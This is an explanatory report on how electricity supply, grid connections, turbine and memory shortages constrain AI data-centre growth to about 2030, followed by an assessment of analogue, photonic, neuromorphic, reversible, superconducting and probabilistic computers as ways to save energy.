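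Two of the shortages the IEA lists concern chips. In 2025 the factories that do advanced packaging, the final stage in which compute dies and memory go into one casing, could not keep up with orders. High-bandwidth memory then became the tighter constraint. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023, and by 2027 they should have more than 1,000. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory also uses three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'.

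A new memory factory takes about two years to start production, so the IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Analysts estimate that until then there will be enough memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year. The shortage holds down electricity demand. If manufacturers solved it quickly, more finished servers would be waiting for power.

### Generating power on site

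Some developers avoid the queue for grid connections by building their own gas-fired power stations. One site in Tennessee installed more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, then used them less once a 150 MW grid connection was ready.

A data centre that relies on its own turbines needs many more of them than its load alone would require. Operators typically want power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of outage a year. A gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time because of breakdowns and maintenance. Suppose a 1 GW data centre uses 100 MW turbines that are each available 95% of the time and fail independently. With ten turbines, all ten would be working only 60% of the time. The table shows how much extra turbines help.

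| Turbines | Installed capacity | Time in a year with less than 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 MW | 1.0 GW | 40% of the year |
| 12 of 100 MW | 1.2 GW | 171 hours |
| 14 of 100 MW | 1.4 GW | 3.7 hours |
| 16 of 100 MW | 1.6 GW | 3 minutes |
| 27 of 50 MW | 1.35 GW | 19 minutes |

Smaller turbines need less spare capacity because each failure removes less power. The IEA estimates that a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, a margin of 30% to 70%. A public grid needs a smaller margin because hundreds of power stations share the reserve. The calculation of spare capacity assumes that failures are independent, but a fault in a single gas pipeline could stop every turbine at once, so the site also needs diesel generators or a store of liquid fuel.

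The spare machines make the electricity expensive. With turbines that are available 85% of the time, it costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. Developers can afford the difference because an AI data centre, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Even at $2,500 per kilowatt, the IEA's price for the smallest turbines, and with 70% spare capacity, the power station would add $4,250 per kilowatt, or about a tenth of the data centre's cost.

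On-site power may not save time, however, because a developer who orders a turbine now joins another queue of about five years. Satellite images of 63 planned power stations, totalling 50 GW, showed in February 2026 that 75% of the capacity had not reached site preparation and 5% was complete. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030, which would supply 9 to 20 GW of data centres after allowing for spare machines. In the United States, on-site gas would cover 6% to 13% of the growth in data centre capacity.

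### Sudden changes in demand

Many large customers change their demand gradually because their machines start and stop at different times. During AI training, thousands of accelerators calculate at the same time and then exchange results, which takes less power, so the site's demand rises and falls repeatedly. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. In one documented case, demand from part of a data centre rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second.

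Such swings are a problem for a grid because it stores almost no energy, so generation has to match demand at every moment. When demand jumps, the extra power at first comes from the motion of the spinning generators, which slow down slightly until the power stations raise their output. Voltage near the site also dips, which can disturb other customers' equipment. If a 1 GW site in Ireland swung by half its capacity, the change would equal about 13% of the country's average metered demand. Such swings are even harder to meet with on-site turbines. A typical turbine can change its output by about half its capacity per minute, so a 30 MW turbine would need 96 seconds to follow the 24 MW jump.

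Batteries can absorb the swings by charging when demand is below average and discharging when it is above. Capacitors handle the fastest changes, which would otherwise wear out the batteries. Covering the 24 MW jump while the turbine caught up would take about 0.3 MWh, roughly what five electric car batteries hold, but the battery would have to deliver it at up to 24 MW. Operators can also keep accelerators busy with pointless calculations during the pauses, which steadies demand but wastes electricity. Grid operators have begun to publish limits on how fast large customers' demand may change. The IEA expects battery capacity at data centres, excluding short-term backup units, to grow from about 5 GW today to 20–25 GW by 2030.

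The same batteries can help a site get connected sooner. Utilities build grids for the few busiest hours of the year, and most of the equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. The IEA calculated in 2025 that if data centres could reduce their demand for about 9 to 88 hours a year (0.1% to 1% of the time), existing electricity systems would have room for all the data centres it expects up to 2035. During those hours a site could run on batteries or generators, reduce cooling, postpone some computing or send it elsewhere. Texas now has a connection route for large customers who let ERCOT cut their power when local lines are full.

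Operators have been reluctant to do this because idle chips are expensive and their contracts often penalise interruptions. A company that rents out space may not know which of its tenants' jobs could wait. But a site that shuts down completely for 88 hours loses only 1% of its yearly output, compared with a full year's output if it waits a year for an unrestricted connection. The IEA therefore thinks faster connections would persuade operators better than payments would. Flexibility doesn't remove every delay, since the site still needs a substation and transformers.

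### How long the limit could last

All of these constraints come from shortages of equipment at particular places and times, which investment can relax. The IEA estimates that powering data centres will take $0.5 trillion to $1 trillion of investment up to 2030, compared with about $3.9 trillion for the data centres themselves and $18 trillion for the whole energy sector. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 GW of projects of all kinds stuck in grid connection queues worldwide, and finds that better use of existing grids and more flexible connections could connect up to 1,600 GW of them in the near term.

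There is still a serious case that electricity will hold back computing for years. Companies can avoid the queue for a grid connection by building their own power stations, but these need scarce turbines and transformers from the same factories that supply public ones. Manufacturers are cautious about expanding, which is reasonable because a factory that opens in 2029 would lose money if the AI boom had ended by then. The newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in* expects them to enlarge existing factories modestly and build few new ones. Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

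AI's rapid growth makes these delays more serious. At the past rate, the power used by the largest training runs would grow about 50-fold in the five years it takes to get a turbine. The top of EPRI's range for a single run in 2030 is 16 GW, nearly two-thirds of the combined power of the AI servers that the memory industry can currently support in a year. Growth probably cannot continue at the past rate, however much a developer is willing to pay.

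Forecasts still show growth under these constraints, but at a slower rate. In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data centre capacity planned for construction by 2030. In 2026 it lowered the near-term part of its fastest-growth scenario because of the bottlenecks, but hardly changed its central forecast. It expects the constraints to ease after 2030. Electricity supply is therefore likely to limit how fast computing grows for the rest of this decade, and for longer in places like Northern Virginia. If the wait for turbines and connections is still five years or more in 2030, despite current investment in both, the case for a lasting limit will be much stronger.

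## Other kinds of computer proposed to save energy

A data centre that cannot get a bigger grid connection can still do more computing if each operation takes less energy. Engineers have proposed several kinds of computer that might save more energy than the next generation of ordinary chips. Each saves energy at a different point in the computing process and has its own drawback.

| Kind of computer | Energy cost it attacks | What reduces the saving |
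|---|---|---|
| Analogue in-memory | Moving data between memory and processor | Conversion to digital signals, low precision |
| Photonic | Charging wires | Lasers, conversion between light and electricity |
| Neuromorphic | Switching that changes nothing | Busy networks, the cost of routing signals |
| Reversible and adiabatic | Heat from charging and draining circuits | Slow operation, extra silicon, losses in the power supply |
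| Superconducting | The energy of each switch | Refrigeration, scarce memory |
| Thermodynamic or probabilistic | Energy spent on overcoming noise | Long averaging, work left to ordinary chips |

### Devices and whole systems

Developers often measure only the part of the machine that does the unusual computing and leave out the memory, converters and control circuits around it. Suppose that part replaces circuits that account for a share *s* of a conventional system's energy, and does their work with *g* times less. The whole system then uses less energy by a factor of

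saving = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*g*)

If *s* is one half, a device 1,000 times as efficient cuts energy use by slightly less than a factor of two. The formula is optimistic because it assumes the new device needs no extra equipment.

Differences in number format further distort the comparison. Efficiency is usually measured in TOPS/W, which equals trillions of operations per joule. The chip in *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) achieves 8.4 TOPS/W with 7-bit inputs, 4-bit parameters and 7-bit outputs, but 1,023 TOPS/W with 1-bit inputs, 2-bit parameters and 1-bit outputs.

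### Arithmetic inside the memory

Fetching a number from external memory takes hundreds of times as much energy as calculating with it, so one way to save energy is to calculate where the number is stored. In an analogue in-memory chip, each memory cell holds one of a neural network's parameters, for example as an electrical conductance. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. The current through each cell is the voltage times the conductance, which is the multiplication the network needs, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up on a shared wire. A column of 256 cells does 256 multiplications and adds the results at once, without moving the parameters.

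The result is a current or a voltage, which a converter at the end of each column turns into a digital number for the rest of the chip. The exact sum of 256 products of 4-bit numbers can need 16 bits, and each extra bit typically multiplies the energy of conversion by two to four. Designers therefore use fewer bits and lose some accuracy. Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization*, conclude that the converter accounts for most of the energy such a chip uses.

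*A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 65-nanometre chip that recognises spoken keywords with 92.0% accuracy across 12 classes of sound. Its memory array did 34 to 136 trillion operations per joule. The whole system was 2.2 times as efficient as the best earlier designs, after an adjustment for differences between them. Those earlier designs were research chips, not commercial processors, and recognising keywords takes far less computation than running a language model.

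Analogue accelerators look more impressive when compared with digital arithmetic. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) compares an analogue accelerator that performs 128 trillion 8-bit operations per joule with a digital design that performs 5 trillion, both made at 28 nanometres and run at 0.8 V. The analogue accelerator is about 26 times as efficient, but the digital design dates from 2018. For language models, *SMART-AIMC* (2026) estimates a 7- to 10-fold advantage over 8-bit digital hardware at the system level. Its method assigns more converter bits to the parts of the model where having fewer would reduce accuracy most.

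Even the 7- to 10-fold figure covers only linear projections, the multiplications by fixed parameters. A language model also multiplies numbers that change with every request, such as those representing the user's text, and an array of stored parameters does not help with these. If linear projections took 80% of a chip's energy and became 8.5 times as efficient, the whole chip would become 3.4 times as efficient. Moving data between the arrays reduces the gain further. When the charge-sharing design's developers modelled a complete system running an image-recognition network, buffers and connecting wires took most of the time and energy.

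The memory must also be large enough for the model's parameters. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes flash memory bonded to a computing chip that holds 4.8 million parameters per square millimetre. At that density, Llama 3.1 405B would fill about 84,000 square millimetres, the silicon area of about 104 H100s. Six H100s have enough external memory to hold the model at 8 bits per parameter.

### Light instead of wires

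Light does not have to charge the glass or silicon channel it travels through, so sending it further takes almost no extra energy. Photonic computers also use light for arithmetic. They encode the inputs in beams, which split, shift in phase and recombine in a mesh of channels. The light that comes out represents the inputs multiplied by the parameters and added up. A 64-by-64 mesh does 4,096 multiply-adds for 64 inputs and 64 outputs, or 32 for each signal that crosses between electronics and light.

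Those crossings limit the saving, as do the laser and the power that holds each phase shift steady. Efficiency figures also depend heavily on what the measurement includes. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) reports 160 trillion operations per joule for the Taichi processor, counting only the chip. For the PACE accelerator, a complete package, it reports 4.21 trillion without the laser and 2.38 trillion with it. By its specifications, the H100, a GPU from 2022, does about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, so PACE has no clear advantage over it.

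*LightMat-HP* (2026) describes a system that combines photonic and electronic parts and can vary its precision. When multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, it performs about 39 billion operations per joule, close to the efficiency of an Nvidia RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card from 2021. Most of the overhead comes from converting between light and electricity and from the digital logic that manages precision and reassembles the results. Larger photonic meshes would spread the conversions over more multiplications, but they lose more light and accumulate more errors.

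The case for photonic computers is stronger where the data already arrive as light, as in telecommunications and some sensors, because the computer doesn't have to convert them to light first.

### Switching only when something happens

Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. A circuit that represents a neuron adds up incoming pulses, called spikes, and sends out a spike of its own when the total passes a threshold. Parts of the chip that receive no spikes do not switch, which lowers dynamic power. If nine-tenths of a network's signals are zero at any moment, the chip can skip nine-tenths of the work.

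Spiking chips lose their energy advantage when many neurons are firing. Each spike needs an address that tells the chip where to send it, and it triggers a fetch from a separate place in memory, whereas a GPU fetches long blocks in order. Sending numbers as spikes can also be wasteful, because a 4-bit value sent as a count can take up to 15 spikes, while an ordinary 4-bit number switches at most four wires.

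Few recent measurements compare the proposed computers with good conventional chips. In 2025, researchers adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as a conventional language model on a small GPU for portable devices and used half the energy. The two models had different designs, so part of the gain may come from the model rather than the chip.

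### Recovering the energy of a switch

A conventional circuit turns ½*CV*² into heat each time it charges a capacitance, whatever the resistance of the path, because nearly the whole supply voltage lies across the transistor when it opens. An adiabatic circuit raises its supply voltage gradually, so the voltage across the transistor stays small. Suppose a steady current charges the capacitance *C* to a voltage *V* in a time *T*, through a resistance *R*. The current is *CV*/*T*, and the heat is the current squared times *R* times *T*:

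heat = (*CV*/*T*)² · *R* · *T* = (*RC*/*T*) · *CV*²

Doubling the charging time *T* halves the heat, as long as *T* is much longer than *RC*, the circuit's resistance times its capacitance. To drain the capacitance, the supply lowers its voltage just as slowly, and the charge flows back into it.

*RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026), which describes software for designing such circuits, adds two losses. One is a fixed loss that occurs because real transistors do not conduct well near their threshold voltage. The other is leakage, which grows with *T*. In an example with a capacitance of 1 femtofarad, a supply of 1 V, a resistance of 10,000 ohms and leakage of 1 nanowatt, *RC* is 10 picoseconds. A full cycle takes four charging times, since the voltage has to rise, hold, fall and wait. The last column of the table compares the number of transistors with that of a conventional chip that runs at 2.5 GHz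 and does the same work per second.

| Charging time | Clock | Heat from charging and draining | Leakage | Total per cycle | Transistors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ns | 2.5 GHz | 200 aJ | 0.4 aJ | 200 aJ | 2× |
| 1 ns | 250 MHz | 20 aJ | 4 aJ | 24 aJ | 20× |
| 2.2 ns | 114 MHz | 9 aJ | 9 aJ | 18 aJ | 44× |
| 10 ns | 25 MHz | 2 aJ | 40 aJ | 42 aJ | 200× |

The factor of two in the first row comes from most adiabatic circuits carrying every signal on a pair of complementary wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. The rest comes from adding copies of the circuit to make up for its lower speed. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that running each chip more slowly saves more energy than the extra chips use. At a tenth of the speed, ten copies together give off a tenth of the heat of one circuit at full speed, until leakage becomes the main source of heat.

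The conventional circuit turns 1,000 aJ into heat if it charges and drains in every cycle. In a typical chip, only about a tenth of the capacitance charges in a given cycle, so the average is 100 aJ. An adiabatic circuit charges one of each pair of wires in every cycle, whether or not the value changes. It would use twice as much energy as the conventional circuit at 2.5 GHz, but a quarter as much at 250 MHz. A conventional chip could also use more silicon and run more slowly at 0.5 V, which would lower its average to 25 aJ, the same as the adiabatic circuit at 250 MHz. An adiabatic chip can lower its voltage too, but its transistors then conduct less well, which raises *R*.

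The circuit also has to be logically reversible. A capacitance can return its charge only through a path that some signal holds open. If the circuit has erased that signal, the charge drains abruptly and all its energy turns to heat. Thornton points out that erasing a bit in an adiabatic circuit therefore dissipates as much energy as an ordinary switch, thousands of times the Landauer limit or more, so reversible logic is useful long before chips approach that limit.

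Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing, is the best recent demonstration of reversible computing. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, who works at Vaire, says it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with a built-in power supply that recovers energy. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that a conventionally driven circuit would have lost 1.41 times as much energy in the adder and 1.77 times as much in a plain array of capacitors, while simulations had predicted a factor of two. The adder figure is consistent with the 30% saving. The chip was made at 22 nanometres and ran at 500 MHz. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe, in *Vaire tips reversible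 resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, that its logic consisted of shift registers and adders that the company had deliberately left unoptimised.

The power supply is the hardest part to improve. In each cycle it has to take back nearly all of the chip's energy and return it, usually with an inductor, a coil that stores energy in a magnetic field. The coil's quality factor, *Q*, measures how little energy it loses. A resonant circuit loses about 2π/*Q* of its stored energy per cycle, or 63% at a *Q* of 10 and 6% at a *Q* of 100. Small metal coils on a chip usually have a *Q* nearer 10.

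In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) argues that poor inductors kept about a dozen earlier adiabatic test chips from leading to a commercial product, though many worked as expected. He proposes superconducting inductors, which store more energy in the same space. He calculates that one layer of them could serve a small control chip for quantum computers, but an accelerator like Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers. He told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

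### Superconducting logic

Superconducting circuits switch using Josephson junctions, in which a thin barrier separates two superconductors. A pulse lasting a few picoseconds represents a 1, and no pulse represents a 0. *Classical Interfaces for Controlling Cryogenic Quantum Computing Technologies* (2025) gives a switching energy of about 0.2 aJ, a fiftieth of the 10 aJ that 2020 processors used to change a bit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2013 experiment in which an adiabatic version of this logic dissipated 0.01 aJ.

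These circuits work at about 4 K, so a refrigerator has to move their heat to room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules for every joule it removes, from (300 − 4.2) ÷ 4.2. Large plants use a few hundred joules and small coolers several thousand. The table assumes 300 joules for a large plant.

| Logic | Energy per switch in the circuit | With a perfect refrigerator | With a large plant |
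|---|---|---|---|
| Standard superconducting | 0.2 aJ | 14 aJ | 60 aJ |
| Adiabatic superconducting | 0.01 aJ | 0.7 aJ | 3 aJ |
| Silicon processors, 2020 | 10 aJ | | |

By this comparison, standard superconducting logic has already lost its advantage, and the adiabatic kind is still ahead by a factor of about three. Yet *Classical Interfaces for Controlling Cryogenic Quantum Computing Technologies* cites a projection that superconducting systems would beat silicon in large computers even with cooling included. The result depends on how much wiring the comparison counts. A complete silicon gate uses between 100 aJ and 100,000 aJ in the list by Ho and colleagues, while superconducting wires carry pulses with very little loss.

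Other equipment adds to the power use. *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* (2026) notes that supplying the junctions with steady current can take more power than switching them. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) puts the power used by cooling and support electronics at tens of watts to kilowatts per system, so the technology currently makes sense only in large installations or beside quantum computers, which need cooling anyway.

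Memory is a further obstacle. In *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic*, Kamal and Pedram (2026) explain that storage takes many junctions, and that each superconducting gate can drive only one other gate, so every branch in a wire needs an extra circuit. They designed, but did not build, a chip with 2.8 million junctions that generates very small images. Its parameters are permanently wired in, and a version that could load a different model would need 31 to 75 million junctions. The most complex superconducting neuromorphic chip they mention that has been made has about 100,000 junctions, while the H100 has 80 billion transistors.

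Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports that a single memory bit operating at −269 °C uses an estimated five times the physical minimum energy, with a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. A refrigerator that used 300 joules to remove each joule of heat would reduce that advantage to roughly 3,000-fold. A usable memory would also need circuits to select, read and write each bit.

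### Noise as a resource

Conventional chips use signals much stronger than thermal noise so that they almost never make errors. Many AI programs, such as image generators, need random numbers, which a conventional chip has to calculate. Thermodynamic or probabilistic computers instead use circuits whose random fluctuations follow the probabilities the program needs.

But generating random numbers is a small part of the work in today's programs. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) measured an Nvidia A100 producing 3.56 billion of them per joule. At that rate, a million random numbers would take 0.28 millijoules, which an H100 uses in less than a millionth of a second. Hardware that only generated random numbers would save almost nothing. Large savings require a different kind of model, in which random sampling replaces most of the arithmetic.

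The American company Extropic proposes a probabilistic computer made entirely of ordinary transistors, which Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) describe in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*. They estimate that it would match a GPU on a simple image benchmark while using about one ten-thousandth of the energy per image, according to The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*. The estimate comes from an analysis of the design, since nobody has built the full machine.

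*Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) gives an even larger estimate, an energy saving of more than ten million-fold for recognising a handwritten digit. It compares the energy scale of the device's fluctuations, about 10<sup>5</sup>*kT*, with digital arithmetic at 1 pJ per multiply-add. The estimate includes only the energies of the device's own elements, so the electronics that would load each image and read the answer could easily use most of the energy in a real machine.

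The best measured result is a much smaller saving. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) describes a machine whose basic units, p-bits, flip at random between 0 and 1 with probabilities that depend on their neighbours. The machine searches for the best arrangement of a million p-bits, and it used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy than a GPU to reach the same quality of solution. The developers built it from reprogrammable digital chips, which are less efficient than custom ones, so a custom version could do better. But the comparison favours their machine, because they used the measured power of the GPU's whole board and a design-tool figure for the reprogrammable chips alone.

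CN101, from Normal Computing, is a digital chip that uses random streams of bits. The share of 1s in a stream represents a number, and feeding two independent streams into an AND gate multiplies them, because both bits are 1 with a probability equal to the product. An AND gate takes about six transistors, compared with about 300 for a 4-bit multiplier. The drawback is that the error falls only with the square root of the stream's length. Representing a number near one half with an error of 1/32, about what 4-bit numbers allow, takes 256 bits. The AND gate's transistors then do about five times as much work as the multiplier's, not counting the circuits that generate the random streams. Some of these errors cancel when a neural network adds up many products, so shorter streams may be enough.

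The chip ran its first test in August 2025, according to *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) by ARIA, the British government agency that funded the project. ARIA presents a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency as the aim of a series of chips and gives no energy measurement for this one. It also says nobody yet knows how far the approach can scale.

### A rival that keeps improving

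A new kind of computer has to beat the conventional chips on sale when it arrives. If conventional efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, it improves 3.6-fold in five years. A new design that is three times as efficient as today's chips but takes five years to reach the market would then be slightly less efficient than the chips on sale, and a tenfold advantage would shrink to less than threefold. The new design may also improve in that time, but converters, lasers and refrigerators benefit much less than digital logic from smaller transistors.

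Conventional manufacturing is also still improving. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM's new "sub-1 nanometre" process is up to 70% more energy-efficient than its 2-nanometre process of 2021, and that IBM expects it on the market within about five years. That gain is larger than Ice River's over the same circuit driven conventionally.

Price is another obstacle. Electricity costs far less than the chip that uses it, so even a rival computer that used no electricity would justify only a modestly higher price. But the slowest circuits in the worked example need dozens of times as many transistors as a conventional chip. Saving energy is worth more at sites that cannot get more power.

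Conventional designs have also taken up the easiest parts of these ideas. Stacked memory and systolic arrays reduce data movement, as in-memory computing does, without converting data to analogue signals. *3D-NAND-CIM* cites a digital in-memory chip that does up to 444 trillion operations per joule on numbers of 1 to 8 bits. Data centres already use light to send data between racks, and manufacturers are moving the optical converters closer to the chips. Processors cut off the clock or power to idle circuits, which gives them some of the benefit of neuromorphic designs.

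In 2012, AMD brought adiabatic ideas to ordinary processors by recovering energy from the circuits that distribute the clock signal. Demaine and colleagues report that this cut overall energy use by 24%, though a saving that large is more plausible for the clock circuits alone. The method suits a clock because its signal rises and falls in every cycle, so none of the charging is unnecessary.

### How the four limits bear on the case

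Frank (2021), in *Reversible Computing*, argued that conventional computing is "approaching hard limits due to fundamental thermodynamic constraints". The thermodynamic minimum energy for erasing a bit is an argument only for reversible computing, because it applies to every other machine that erases bits. Chips still use far more energy than this minimum, so it is not yet a pressing reason to adopt reversible computing. Thornton's argument that erasure wastes the whole energy of a switch is a better reason to want reversible logic today, and it depends on how circuits work rather than on the thermodynamic minimum.

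The practical floor for CMOS supports more of these proposals. Ho and colleagues' ceiling covers conventional chips, so analogue, photonic, reversible and superconducting machines could in principle exceed it. CN101 may not, because its transistors switch and lose energy like any others. The ceiling on arithmetic is probably 15 to 20 years away, but the energy needed to fetch data already limits accelerators. In-memory computing, which reduces that fetching, therefore has the most immediate case, and it would be equally strong if transistors had no limit.

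Heat removal does not yet limit flat chips enough to require a new kind of computer. It would matter more for stacked chips, where slow reversible circuits or cool in-memory arrays could fill layers in which ordinary logic would run too hot. Superconducting chips make heat removal harder, since removing 100 W at 4 K would take about 30 kW of refrigeration power even at a large plant.

Electricity supply is the limit that computing is most likely to reach this decade. Any computer that did the same work with less power would help, but companies can already buy large numbers of newer conventional chips that do this. No alternative to conventional chips has yet run a large language model with less energy than a current accelerator. Even on an optimistic schedule, the alternatives would reach data centres around 2030, when the IEA expects the power shortage to begin easing. The case for them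 would be much stronger if the shortage lasted well beyond then.
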